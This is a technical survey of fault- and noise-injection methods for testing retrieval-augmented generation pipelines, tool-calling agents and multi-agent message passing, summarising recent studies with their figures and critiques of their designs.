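In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a retriever finds passages for a language model to answer from. Software first cuts the documents into passages and builds an index of them. When a query arrives, a keyword retriever scores each passage by the words it shares with the query, giving rare words more weight (the standard formula is BM25). A dense retriever turns the query and the passages into vectors (embeddings) and scores each passage by how closely its vector's direction matches the query's. A slower model, the reranker, may then reorder the top 20 or so passages. Finally, the system adds the top passages to the prompt until it reaches a length limit.

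Testers can inject noise at each step:

| Step | Change | Error it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Add typos, reword it, add needless detail | Hurried typing, a rambling customer |
| Query vector | Add small random numbers | Rounding, a slightly different wording |
| Ranking | Reorder, drop or replace results | A weak reranker, a page missing from the index |
| Packing | Lower the length limit | Long passages that crowd out the right one |
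| Passage text | Remove the answer, restate it or contradict it | An incomplete, edited or outdated page |

If testers drop a passage, they need to decide whether the next one moves up. If it doesn't, the prompt also gets shorter, which may affect the answer by itself. When they remove an answer, they should look for it in the other passages too, since help pages often repeat each other. (Errors from scanned pages also end up in the passage text.)

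Noise in the query vector is easy to control precisely. Let q be the query's vector, and let a and b be the vectors of two passages, with a ranked first. If testers add a random vector ε to q, b overtakes a when

ε · (b − a) > q · (a − b)

The right side is the gap between the two scores. If each entry of ε varies independently with standard deviation σ, the left side has standard deviation σ × |a − b|. If the gap is 0.02, the two passage vectors are 0.63 apart, and σ is 0.02, the passages swap places about 6% of the time. Adding noise to the vector finds fragile rankings without anyone writing new wordings, but a randomly shifted vector may not match anything a customer would say. Testers can choose a sensible σ by measuring how far the vector moves when people reword real questions.

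### Why keyword and dense retrievers fail on different queries

In *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025) altered questions in five ways. GPT-4o added redundant detail, made the tone more formal or made the question ambiguous. A program put typos into 10% or 25% of the words by replacing letters with adjacent ones on the keyboard. They made five versions of every question for each kind of change and first tested the retrievers alone. The table shows the percentage of relevant documents that one dense and one keyword retriever returned in their top five results.

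| Questions | Retriever | Original | Redundant detail | Formal tone | Typos in 25% of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needing several Wikipedia pages | Dense | 71.8 | 66.9 | 69.3 | 47.8 |
| | Keyword | 60.8 | 44.7 | 54.2 | 41.9 |
| From Google searches | Dense | 64.6 | 55.1 | 61.7 | 34.4 |
| | Keyword | 35.9 | 23.6 | 32.8 | 17.1 |
| Biomedical | Dense | 36.1 | 33.0 | 34.8 | 27.8 |
| | Keyword | 45.2 | 25.0 | 37.9 | 29.9 |

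Redundant detail harmed the keyword retriever far more than the dense retriever. In one example, a short question about the dates of the Cannes film festival became a long sentence that also mentioned actors, filmmakers and France. In a keyword search, each added word can match passages about something else. A dense retriever condenses the whole sentence into one vector, which presumably still points mostly towards the festival.

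Perçin and colleagues conclude that keyword retrievers are more robust to typos. This may be because a misspelt word simply stops matching and leaves the other words unaffected, whereas a dense model splits it into unfamiliar fragments, which can shift the whole vector. But much of the keyword retriever's advantage comes from measuring robustness in points lost, since the dense retriever started with a higher score on the first two of the three question sets. Measured by the share of its original score that each retriever kept, the keyword retriever was slightly ahead on the first set (69% against 66%) and behind on the other two (48% against 53%, and 66% against 77%).

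The researchers then tested three small language models without a retriever. Typos did a lot of harm when the models had no documents, but when given the correct documents, the models mostly recovered, especially from lighter typos. Testing the language model alone would therefore exaggerate the harm typos do to it inside a system with good retrieval.

In the full pipeline, answers to the Google questions largely improved or worsened with retrieval. On the biomedical questions, redundant detail hardly affected retrieval with a dense retriever, yet the answers became much worse. For one pairing of retriever and language model, changes in the answers had a correlation of only 0.05 with changes in retrieval, but 0.35 with changes in the model's answers when it had the correct documents. Even 0.35 is weak, so it only suggests where to look for the cause, but a better retriever would probably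 help little in this case.

The results for ambiguity are harder to interpret because the researchers asked GPT-4o to make the questions unclear. Some of the answers no longer counted as correct may have been reasonable replies to a different question.

In some systems, the language model decides whether to search. In *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026) had people reword questions without changing their meaning. In up to 55% of cases, at least one of two rewordings changed the model's decision. Some of these changes would probably occur even if the same question were repeated word for word. In one setting, spelling errors lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 50.6%.

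Lighter noise can be almost harmless. *RAFT* (2026), which presents a retrieval system for troubleshooting, reports that swapping two neighbouring letters in 2% of the longer words changed the hit rate by at most 0.33 percentage points. Removing 40% of the updates from a support case lowered the hit rate by at most 1.3 points.

### RARE and its robustness rule

Zeng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RARE*, altered both queries and documents. They generated 48,322 questions from financial, economic and policy reports and tested nine language models on 6,000 of them. They altered the queries by changing characters or words, changing the grammar or adding irrelevant information. They altered the documents by deleting the answer, or by translating the text into another language and back, which keeps the answer but changes the wording. In another condition, they gave the models the top three results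 from each of three real retrievers.

What counts as robust depends on whether the model can answer without any documents:

| Documents | Model knew the answer | Model didn't know the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Contain the answer | Correct answer | Correct answer |
| Don't contain the answer | Correct answer | "No such info" |

The document score, for example, is

(1 ÷ |D′|) × Σ f(φ(q, d′), a)

where D′ is the set of altered documents, φ(q, d′) is the system's reply to question q with document d′, a is the correct answer, and f is 1 if the reply follows the rule and 0 if it doesn't. The query score varies q instead and keeps the correct documents.

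| Model | Query score | Document score | Real retrieval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.645 | 0.438 | 0.576 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.612 | 0.395 | 0.351 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.631 | 0.469 | 0.592 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.586 | 0.499 | 0.602 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.549 | 0.472 | 0.337 |

Larger models usually did better overall, and questions that needed several facts were generally harder than those that needed one. Zeng and colleagues conclude that models consistently do worst with altered documents. This holds for seven of the nine models, but GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 8B did even worse with real retrieval.

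Two design choices weaken the comparison between queries and documents. Because the query score always uses the correct documents, the typos never reach a retriever, where Perçin and colleagues found much of the damage. The researchers also instructed the models to answer strictly from the documents and to reply "no such info" if the documents were unrelated to the question. A model that knows the answer but obeys this instruction loses points when the documents lack the answer. Obeying would be better for the voice assistant, because its return policies can change.

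### Replacing passages at random

Muthyam (2026), in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, injected noise after retrieval by replacing each retrieved passage, with a fixed probability, by a random one from the index. The study used 500 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs and measured the hit rate, which is the share of questions for which at least one passage came from the right paragraph, and F1, which here measures how many words the reply shares with the correct answer. The results are averages over four configurations.

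| Passages replaced | Hit rate | Answer text in the prompt | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.711 | 0.672 | 0.548 |
| 20% | 0.639 | 0.604 | 0.485 |
| 30% | 0.561 | 0.541 | 0.442 |

The hit rate fell about as much as would be expected from replacing the passages. If each question had exactly one useful passage, going from 10% to 30% noise would leave 78% of the hits (0.7 ÷ 0.9), and the measured figure was 79%. F1 fell to 81% of its earlier value, so the answers got worse roughly in proportion to the missing evidence, and there is little sign that the random passages also misled the model.

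Muthyam's tests without noise show that retrieving more text can make answers worse. Going from two passages to five raised the hit rate from 0.726 to 0.834 but lowered F1 from 0.510 to 0.426. With five passages of up to 120 tokens each, the answer text reached the prompt for 82% of questions, yet F1 was only 0.242. Muthyam suggests that the longer context overloaded the model or that the software cut it off. The question came after the passages in the prompt, so the 512-token limit may have removed it. The language model was small and old, and newer ones accept far longer prompts.

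### What random replacement leaves out

A random passage is usually off topic, so a model can easily ignore it. If the voice assistant searches for the heater returns policy and gets instructions for descaling a kettle, it probably won't use them. A real retriever is more likely to return the policy for a different heater.

Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, measured how distracting such a passage is. They gave a model one passage that didn't contain the answer, allowed it to decline, and calculated

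distracting effect = 1 − P(model declines)

With dense retrievers, over 60% of questions had at least one passage in the top ten with a distracting effect above 0.8. Adding one such distractor to a prompt that also contained the right passage lowered a small model's accuracy by about 6 points. Better retrievers returned more harmful distractors because they are better at finding text that resembles an answer. Testers can replace the right passage with a high-ranking one that lacks the answer.

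Reordering passages seems to matter less. In the main experiment, moving the one relevant passage among weak distractors changed accuracy by up to about 4 points. But with real search results, no deliberate order did significantly better than a random one, probably because relevant passages and strong distractors both ended up in the best positions.

Random replacement also leaves out passages that are on topic but wrong. Yang, Ma and Du (2026), in *RAGStress*, turned multiple-choice questions into short reference articles and then corrupted the articles. Each model answered 700 questions. The table averages the results across three levels of corruption severity.

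| Model | No documents | Clean documents | Uninformative filler | Contradiction | False answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 89.2% | 74.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7% | 99.4% | 98.2% | 51.0% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1% | 100.0% | 99.0% | 42.1% | 29.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3% | 98.6% | 94.0% | 31.7% | 27.2% |

With clean documents, every model scored close to 100%, which hid large differences between them. Qwen3-32B answered more questions correctly than Claude Opus 4.6 without documents, but was far more likely to give a false answer when the documents contained one.

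Yang and colleagues suggest that models discard off-topic text more easily than fluent misinformation, but their filler doesn't really test this because it must still have contained most of the answers. Llama 3.1 8B answered 42.3% of the questions without documents and 94.0% with the filler. Comparing results against a run without documents is a good way to check that an operator has removed what it was supposed to.

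Muthyam also made each replacement independently of the others, but if the page on heater returns were missing from the index, the system would lack the evidence for every question about returning a heater.

### Not retrieved, cut or unused

When an answer is wrong, the system may have failed to retrieve the evidence needed to answer correctly, it may have retrieved the evidence but dropped it before the prompt, or the model may have had the evidence in its prompt and not used it correctly. To tell these apart, testers mark the evidence for each question in advance and save the full list of results and the final prompt. They then attribute each wrong answer to the first step where the evidence was missing, or to the model if the evidence was in the prompt.

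The failure categories must not overlap. Muthyam counts a "packing failure" whenever the answer text is missing from the prompt, which includes questions whose evidence the retriever never found. At 30% noise, the retrieval failure rate is 0.439 and the packing failure rate is 0.459, so packing itself may account for only about 0.02. That figure is rough, because he looked for the right paragraph when checking retrieval but for the answer's text when checking the prompt. In one configuration, the answer text appeared in more prompts than the right paragraph did, since a short answer can turn up in an unrelated passage.

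Tian, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *RAGExplorer*, apply the checks in order. They record a retrieval failure if less than 70% of the marked evidence is among the candidates for reranking, and a cut if less than 70% reaches the prompt. They count the evidence as unused only if all of it was in the prompt. In one case study, two ways of dividing documents into passages gave nearly equal accuracy. Passages that didn't overlap led to fewer retrieval failures but more cuts, a difference that accuracy alone would have hidden and that suggested adding a reranker.

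Suppose the appliance company's testers change words in the retriever's copy of each query but not in the answer writer's. The retriever returns 20 passages, and five go into the prompt.

| Evidence | Clean: questions | Clean: wrong answers | Noise: questions | Noise: wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not retrieved | 20 | 12 | 60 | 34 |
| Retrieved but cut | 12 | 7 | 30 | 17 |
| In the prompt | 368 | 37 | 310 | 31 |
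| Total | 400 | 56 | 400 | 82 |

The answer writer is right about 90% of the time when it has the evidence, with or without noise, so the errors that noise adds come from retrieval and packing. *When Failures Propagate* (Pothuru, Setty and Vidra, 2026) points out that in a system that searches several times, a later search can repair an earlier miss. In such a system, testers should record the evidence after every search.

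### Correct answers that hide a retrieval failure

In this example, noise leaves 58 more questions without their evidence but produces only 26 more wrong answers. Under noise, the assistant answers 39 questions correctly without the evidence, compared with 13 in the clean run. Those answers may come from training data, inference from a related passage or a guess. A tester who looks only at the answers would greatly underestimate the damage to retrieval.

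Models often answer correctly even when the retrieved passages don't contain enough information. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that leading models of the time were correct in 35% to 62% of such cases. Newer models have probably memorised more.

The simplest check is to ask every question several times without retrieval, since one correct reply may be luck. Suppose the answer writer reliably answers 150 of the 400 questions this way, and all 26 additional errors fall among the other 250. Accuracy then drops by 10.4 points on those 250, which is the better figure for judging the retriever, and by 6.5 points on the whole set, which is closer to what customers would notice.

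This check misses some cases. Joren and colleagues removed the questions a model could answer without any passages, and still found correct answers where the passages were insufficient. An incomplete passage may help the model recall the answer or narrow down the possibilities. Testers should therefore also check whether the prompt supports each correct answer. Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge whether passages were sufficient, and it agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. But it judges only whether the passages support some plausible answer, so it would count a passage with the wrong deadline as sufficient.

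A more direct test changes the fact in the passages. The testers replace "30 days" with "45 days" wherever it appears and ask for the deadline again. If the assistant still answers 30, it is probably relying on memory. *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models* (2024) uses such a swap and measures

Y = log [P(swapped answer) ÷ P(true answer)]

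which is positive when the model favours the passage over its memory. This requires access to the model's probabilities, but comparing the replies is enough for most purposes.

Retrieval can also spoil an answer the model already knew. In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, Yigit-Sert (2026) gave GPT-4o three passages for each of 74 questions it had answered correctly without documents. With three false passages, it got 56.8% of the questions wrong. It got 37.8% wrong with passages that were meant to be correct, possibly because automatic search had picked incomplete ones, so only the difference of 19 points can be attributed to the false information.

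## Perturbing messages, tool results and structured fields

Besides retrieved passages, components pass each other requests, tool results and records with named fields. Suppose a customer asks the voice assistant when a heater will arrive. The assistant sends the order number to the order database, which replies with the status (shipped), the delivery date (14 May) and whether the customer must sign (yes). To see what happens when this reply is faulty, testers place a small program called an interceptor between the database and the answer writer.

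### How an interceptor works

An interceptor catches a message after the sender has finished it and before the receiver reads it. Zhou and colleagues write what it does as

φ(m, S) → (m′, S′)

where m is the original message, m′ is the delivered one, and S is the state of the delivery system, such as the queue of waiting messages. Changing m alters the content. Changing S can delay a message, repeat it or move it behind a later one.

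Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, built an interceptor called MCP-Injector for agents that reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. It handles each tool call in four steps:

1. It reads the tool's name and the agent's request.
2. It decides whether to inject a fault, using a list of faults with their probabilities and a random seed.
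3. It forwards the call and alters the result, or it returns an error or nothing at all.
4. It logs what it did.

The agent's code needs no changes. But a fixed seed reproduces the same faults only if the agent makes the same calls, which it may not do.

The log should record the original and delivered messages, the time, the rule that triggered the fault and a message identifier, so that testers can trace what the receiver did with the message. MCP-Injector also tags altered responses so that logging programs can identify them. Testers who add such tags should check that they never reach the language model, which might use them to detect that a result is false.

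### Operators for each type of data

An operator is one specific way of altering data. The table applies the main ones to the database's reply.

| Data | Operator | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whole message | Drop | No reply arrives |
| Whole message | Delay | The reply arrives 15 seconds late |
| Whole message | Duplicate | The same reply arrives twice |
| Whole message | Replay an old one | Yesterday's reply arrives, with the status "packing" |
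| Required field | Remove | The reply has no delivery date |
| Category | Swap for another valid value | "Shipped" becomes "cancelled" |
| Yes/no value | Flip | The customer need not sign |
| Number or date | Change, but keep the format | 14 May becomes 24 May |
| Statement | Replace with a plausible false one | "Left in the porch" becomes "left with a neighbour" |

A false value should be one that the field could hold. If testers change the status to "shxpped", ordinary code may reject the reply before the language model sees it, so the test would cover only the code. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, kept the type and shape of each tool result but changed a number by 20% to 60%, dropped an item from a list or replaced a field. Lee, Kim and Woo (2026), in *MA-Mesh*, damaged agents' outputs more crudely, by replacing, deleting and shuffling parts of them before other agents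 read them. Shuffled text is presumably easier to spot than a fluent false sentence, so a system that copes with shuffling may still accept the false sentence.

Testers also have to decide whether to change related fields. If they change the delivery date but leave a note that says "arriving Thursday 14 May", the reply contradicts itself. *SSCBench* (He, Dong et al., 2026) deliberately introduced such contradictions in a simulated airline. The researchers moved the return date of a round trip earlier, so that it no longer fitted the outbound flight in the same tool result. Agents built on five recent models used the false date in all 149 runs that counted. When the researchers changed a payment's category but not its identifier, agents used the false category in 89 of 150 runs. Testers should leave a contradiction in place to test whether the receiver checks what it gets, and change every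 related field to imitate an error that nobody could detect from the message alone.

Some messages trigger real-world actions, such as booking a courier to collect a return. If testers drop the booking request, no courier comes. If they drop the confirmation instead, the courier is already booked, and the assistant may book a second one if it tries again. The assistant's log looks the same in both cases, so testers have to check the courier company's records.

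In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) recorded such effects separately from the system under test. In 200 trials with a crash or a replayed request, each of three simple designs carried out 117 actions more than once. The full design repeated none. Its safeguards included giving every action an identifier so that the receiving system would carry it out only once. When Xu switched off the step that checks the receiving system's records after a crash, still no action ran twice, but the agent could not determine the action's outcome in any of the 100 trials where the crash came just after it. The full design handled about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one.

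### Explicit errors and plausible wrong values

Agents notice an error message far more often than a wrong value. Kraishan injected one fault per run into 24 tasks with six models and had another model judge whether the agent treated the tool's result as a problem. They did in 91.3% of runs with an explicit error, such as a timeout, but in only 58.8% of runs with a plausible wrong value. Agents also treated the result as a problem in 26.8% of clean runs where the call had succeeded, so some of the 58.8% are probably false alarms. Prompting the agent to check every result made no clear difference in the two models given that instruction.

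*AgentCheck* (2026) found a similar gap with five agent configurations. On average, they passed 8.6 to 10 of every 10 tests when a tool failed to run properly, but only 4.2 to 5.2 when it returned poor data.

Measuring success by comparing stored data can miss this harm. An agent that reads a false delivery date and repeats it to the customer changes no stored data. In Kraishan's study, 60.4% of runs with a wrong value left the stored data in the same state as a clean run. Two clean runs matched each other only 63.3% of the time, so by this measure the wrong values had little effect. For the voice assistant, whose main product is an answer, the measure would miss most of the damage.

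### Confirming that the fault reached its target

A scheduled fault may never occur. Two of Kraishan's faults, a missing tool and a renamed parameter, could occur only if the agent called the affected tool. They occurred in 71% and 74% of their runs, respectively. In the study by Iannillo and colleagues, no fault occurred in 55 of the 450 runs that should have had one. In at least 17 of these, the agent made no tool call and still gave a plausible answer. In a run with scheduled faults, one agent worked out unit conversions from memory, and a model acting as judge gave it 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task.

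Over all 450 pairs of runs, the average task-completion score fell by 60%, from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Without the 55 runs that had no faults, it fell by 67%. The first figure measures the overall effect of this mixture of faults, and the second measures its effect on runs where faults occurred. Testers should report both, because removing runs can distort a comparison between agents. In this study, agents in one software framework encountered an average of 8.6 faults per run, while those in the other two encountered 2.3 and 1.8. The first group may have handled errors worse, or it may just have made more calls and so encountered more errors.

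The mixture came from 57,240 discussions in public software projects. Of the failures that the researchers used, 91.3% lasted until somebody fixed them. People are more likely to report a lasting fault than a passing one, so Iannillo and colleagues treat the mixture as a stress test rather than an estimate of everyday conditions. They found no sign that a model with 120 billion parameters withstood faults better than a related one with 20 billion, but the uncertainty was too large to rule out a modest difference.

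An injected fault can occur and still have no effect on the result. A later step may restore a flipped field from a cache, or a request sent to the wrong tool may get the same result the right tool would have given. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) therefore requires a misdirected call to reach a tool that behaves differently. A missing reply also doesn't prove that the injection worked, since the request may have failed earlier for another reason. In his first trials with lost and delayed responses, Xu kept no direct record of whether the injection had worked. He left those results unchanged, added the missing record-keeping and ran a separate set of trials.

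Many of these problems show up in a rehearsal. Before collecting data, Kraishan ran a self-test on every task to check that:

- clean runs contained no injected faults
- each fault occurred exactly once, at or after the chosen step
- a corrupted value differed from the original but kept its type
- the data behind the tool stayed unchanged
- the same inputs produced the same fault again.

Before claiming that an agent ignored good evidence, testers have to check when the evidence arrived. He et al. blocked a change to a flight reservation but let the tool report success. Agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs. In 57 of those 101, the agent never saw the unchanged reservation. In 27 it saw the reservation only after relying on the report, and in 17 it saw it before. Only those 17 runs show an agent going wrong despite having the evidence. The other 84 might be fixed more simply,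 by having the agent check the reservation before telling the customer that it has changed.

### What faulty messages did in more than 29,000 runs

Zhou and colleagues carried out a much larger test of messages between agents. Their study, *When Messages Go Wrong*, covers more than 29,000 runs of 100 tasks in five areas: online shopping, website administration, a discussion forum, software repair and office work. They used three models (DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B) and three workflows:

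- **Sequential:** a planner instructs a worker, a verifier checks the worker's evidence, and a decision agent gives the result.
- **Hierarchical:** a supervisor instructs the worker, then checks the evidence and decides.
- **Flat:** the sequential chain, plus a direct route that carries the worker's evidence to the decision agent.

The researchers could interfere with a request for work, a tool's result, or the evidence that the worker hands over at the end. The main experiment used one fault in the request, losing it, and five in the evidence: losing it, delaying it past its deadline, removing part of it, altering its meaning, and replacing it with an old version. Of the 15,882 faults that reached their targets, 80.2% ended in a failed task.

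Zhou and colleagues call a failure silent if the workflow carries on without an immediate rejection or stop and then fails. They had complete records for 8,335 failures, roughly two thirds of the total, and 20.7% of these were silent. The share depended heavily on the fault:

| Fault | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Part of the evidence missing | 76.2% |
| Meaning of the evidence altered | 26.3% |
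| Old evidence replayed | 10.0% |
| Request lost | 2.3% |
| Evidence lost or too late | 0% |

When a whole message is missing, the software usually stops or reports a timeout, but a message that has lost three of its fields is still readable, so the next agent carries on. Partial losses also happen outside experiments. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of a collection of scientific tools, describes how shortened results and missing metadata can lead an agent to claim more than its evidence supports.

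The 20.7% average depends on how often the researchers injected each fault, so a company should weight the rate for each fault by how often that fault appears in its own logs.

The definition of failure also raises the figure for missing content. In some tasks, a run succeeds only if the expected evidence supports the final result. In one forum task, the verifier accepted a message that lacked three required fields, and the run counted as a failure even though the final answer was correct. This rule is sensible when a company needs to justify its answers, but it means that removing required evidence can cause a failure almost by definition. The 76.2% figure therefore doesn't measure how often users would have received wrong answers.

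The most harmful fault depended on the task. In the flat workflow, altered evidence caused 99.6% of shopping tasks to fail but only 3.1% of software repairs. Missing evidence caused 53.0% of shopping tasks and all software repairs to fail. Testing only one of these tasks would lead to the wrong ranking of the two faults for the other.

Most of these experiments altered the messages directly. In a separate set of 3,600 runs, the researchers disturbed the underlying network instead, and 36.0% of them showed none of the symptoms being tracked. A fixed network delay sometimes made a message late (58.3%) and sometimes caused a timeout (41.7%). Altering messages directly is the easier way to study what agents do with a faulty message, but it doesn't measure how often a company's network will produce one.

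### Why the same loss matters at one stage and not another

The stage made a large difference in the website administration tasks. The table gives success rates for DeepSeek V4 Flash when one message never arrived, using only tasks that had succeeded in the matching clean run.

| Workflow | Request lost | Tool result lost | Evidence lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 90.7% | 72.2% | 0% |
| Hierarchical | 94.6% | 62.5% | 0% |
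| Flat | 87.0% | 75.9% | 94.4% |

In these tasks the worker uses its tools repeatedly, so it may get another chance to see what it missed. In the sequential and hierarchical workflows, the agents received a later table of data in 82 of the 110 runs with a lost tool result, and 74 of those 82 succeeded. All 28 runs without a later table failed. The evidence handoff comes after the worker has finished using its tools, and none of the 110 runs with lost evidence included another tool call.

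Losing a request or tool result always caused the forum, software and office tasks to fail, and the researchers found no later step in these tasks that fetched the information again. Whatever the stage, a loss does little damage if the system will fetch the same information again or already holds another copy. The appliance company could therefore start by injecting noise into messages that the assistant receives only once.

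### Testing the advantage of the second path

Across all faults in the study, the flat workflow completed 53.0% of its tasks, compared with 3.3% for the sequential workflow and 3.2% for the hierarchical one. In a matched comparison, switching to the flat workflow rescued 19.3% to 27.0% of failed runs, while switching models rescued only 0.2% to 4.5%.

The flat workflow's reliability advantage depends on where the researchers put the fault. Its direct route carries the worker's evidence to the decision agent without passing through the interceptor, so a fault in the handoff to the verifier can't affect that copy. When the evidence message was lost, the flat workflow's success rate was about 66 points higher than that of either alternative. When the fault was in the request or the tool result, before the two routes separate, the difference was at most 0.7 points.

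Five of the six faults in the main experiment occurred at the handoff, where the second route helps most. The second route's average advantage would have been much smaller if the faults had been divided evenly among the three stages.

A follow-up experiment tested this explanation by letting false evidence reach more routes. It also included a protected version of the sequential workflow, which checks the evidence and fetches it again if the check fails. Each cell gives the number of successful runs out of 18.

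| Where the false evidence appeared | Sequential | Sequential with protection | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| First handoff only | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| First handoff and repeat deliveries | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Every route | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Once the fault reached the second route, the flat workflow failed every time. Its advantage comes from having an untouched copy of the evidence, not from being better at detecting a false one. A second route is still useful when faults are likely to affect one connection at a time, but it won't help if the worker's own output is wrong or if both routes depend on a server that fails.

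The second route also did little against silent failures. Among runs with complete records, 17.6% of sequential runs and 16.6% of flat runs failed silently. The flat workflow had far fewer failures overall, so silent ones made up more than half of its failures. Task success can also hide errors. In one set of faulty runs, the flat workflow completed every task, but in 97.2% of the runs an agent had accepted incorrect evidence.

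Testers evaluating a system with a backup route should therefore inject the same fault once before the routes separate and once after. In the voice assistant, for example, they would alter the rewritten query before the split, and then alter only the retriever's copy.

### ReliabilityBench

Faulty messages and oddly worded requests can occur together, and a system that succeeds once may fail when run again. ReliabilityBench, by Gupta, measures the effects of repeated runs, rewording and tool faults together. The tool faults include timeouts, rate limits, incomplete replies, outdated data and changed field names.

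The experiments tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Each model ran both as a ReAct agent, which alternates between reasoning and tool calls, and as a Reflexion agent, which also reviews its failures before trying again. Each agent attempted every task twice at each combination of three rewording levels and two fault levels, for 480 episodes per model. Another 320 episodes compared types of fault, bringing the total to 1,280.

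The success rate with Gemini fell to about 84% when testers combined the stronger rewording with faults in roughly one tool call in six. Faults lowered ReAct's success rate by 7.5 percentage points and Reflexion's by 10. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults and Reflexion from 35 of 52. Gupta concludes that simpler agents cope better under stress, but with so few faults, the difference in recovery could be due to chance. GPT-4o cost 82 times as much as Gemini and did no better overall.

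The comparison of fault types is weaker still. Each type had 80 episodes:

| Faults injected | Failed episodes (of 80) |
|---|---|
| Timeouts only | 1 |
| Incomplete replies only | 2 |
| A mixture | 3 |
| Call limits only | 5 |

Gupta reports that call limits do the most harm. The mixture of faults did less damage than call limits alone, so Gupta suggests that variety may help agents adapt, but that suggestion rests on two episodes. Even the gap between one failure and five would arise by chance about 20% of the time if the episodes were independent.

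The benchmark's design is more useful than its results. Testing all combinations can reveal whether rewording and faults together do more harm than their separate effects would predict, but this takes far more data. A success rate of 84% from 80 episodes has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. Two runs per task are also too few to estimate how often a system would succeed ten times in a row. Tests of two older models on 20 simulated tasks don't support a rule as general as Gupta's, which advises developers to expect 70% to 80% in production from a system that scores 90% on an ordinary benchmark.

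### Tools that inject and trace

Testers no longer have to write an interceptor from scratch, because several tools from 2026 combine injection with tracing, which records a run as a set of linked operations. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents one called llmmas-otel. It uses OpenTelemetry, an open standard that records each operation, such as a model call or a message, as a "span" with a start, an end and descriptive labels. Developers mark the important steps in their existing code and run the task once without faults. They then write a rule, such as "shorten the planner's message to the coder", and run the task again.

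The tool can delay, drop or shorten messages between agents, and make tools and models time out or return malformed output. An injected fault appears as extra labels on the span where it happened, so the clean and faulty records keep the same structure and testers can compare them step by step. By default, a message span holds a short preview of the text and a fingerprint computed from it. The fingerprint shows whether two messages are identical but not how they differ, so testers need to save the full messages as well if they want to measure the difference. The tool doesn't yet compare runs automatically.

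Seyedghorban and colleagues demonstrated it by adding a delay of one second and calculating

amplification = extra running time ÷ injected delay

The experiment used 30 programming tasks, each run five times per condition. In a simple two-agent system, average amplification was 1.05 for a delayed model call and 1.30 for a delayed message. In ChatDev, a larger system in which several agents write software together, the averages were 48.1 and 59.2, so one second of delay appeared to add almost a minute.

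These larger figures probably reflect ordinary variation more than the delay. The medians were only 13.9 for the model call and 6.6 for the message, which means that a few very slow runs raised the averages. The medians also reverse the order of the two faults. If ChatDev's running time varies by a minute between clean runs, dividing that minute by a one-second delay gives an amplification of 60 even if the fault has no effect. Seyedghorban and colleagues don't report how much the clean runs varied. Testers could first compare clean runs with each other, then try delays of 1, 10 and 30 seconds to see whether the extra time grows with the delay.

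AgentChaos, which Tan, Sun and colleagues presented in 2026, injects faults into the web traffic between an agent and its language model. It offers 65 fault configurations and needs no changes to the agent's code, so a company can use it on a supplier's software that it can't edit. Its developers report that shortened and empty replies spread silently and that shortened ones were especially hard to diagnose. Zhou and colleagues found similar results for messages between agents.

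The choice depends mainly on which boundary the testers need to reach. An interceptor on tool calls, such as MCP-Injector, suits the order database if the assistant uses MCP. It could not alter the rewritten query on its way to the answer writer, because that is an internal message, not a tool call. AgentChaos could alter the rewriter's output as the model returns it, but the error would then reach both the retriever and the answer writer. To change only one copy, the testers would have to mark the handoff for that copy in the assistant's own code, as llmmas-otel allows.

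## Perturbing sensor data, detections and numerical scores

The components of a self-driving car pass numbers to each other, while the voice assistant's components mostly pass text. A camera produces an image, an object detector turns the image into a list of nearby objects, and a planner uses the list to steer and brake. The detector passes on positions, sizes and confidence scores, any of which can be slightly wrong, whereas the crop-damage system's first model passed on only a yes-or-no decision. The planner gets a new list several times a second, so how long an error lasts matters as well as how large it is.

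### Corrupting the image

The usual way to test image models comes from ImageNet-C, a set of damaged copies of ImageNet photographs. The early version in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018) had 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage at five severities each, or 75 test conditions. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) distinguished such common corruptions from worst-case changes. Researchers still use the suite, though *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out severity 5 because it often hides the object the model must recognise.

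The severity numbers are hard to compare. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each severity level changes an image. Its measures include PSNR, which compares the original and degraded images pixel by pixel, and LPIPS, which uses a neural network to estimate how different they look. More damage lowers PSNR and raises LPIPS.

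| Corruption | Severity | PSNR (dB) | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 1 | 13.9 | 0.21 |
| Random noise | 3 | 15.8 | 0.51 |
| JPEG compression | 5 | 24.4 | 0.42 |
| Elastic distortion | 2 | 12.8 | 0.51 |
| Elastic distortion | 3 | 18.7 | 0.21 |

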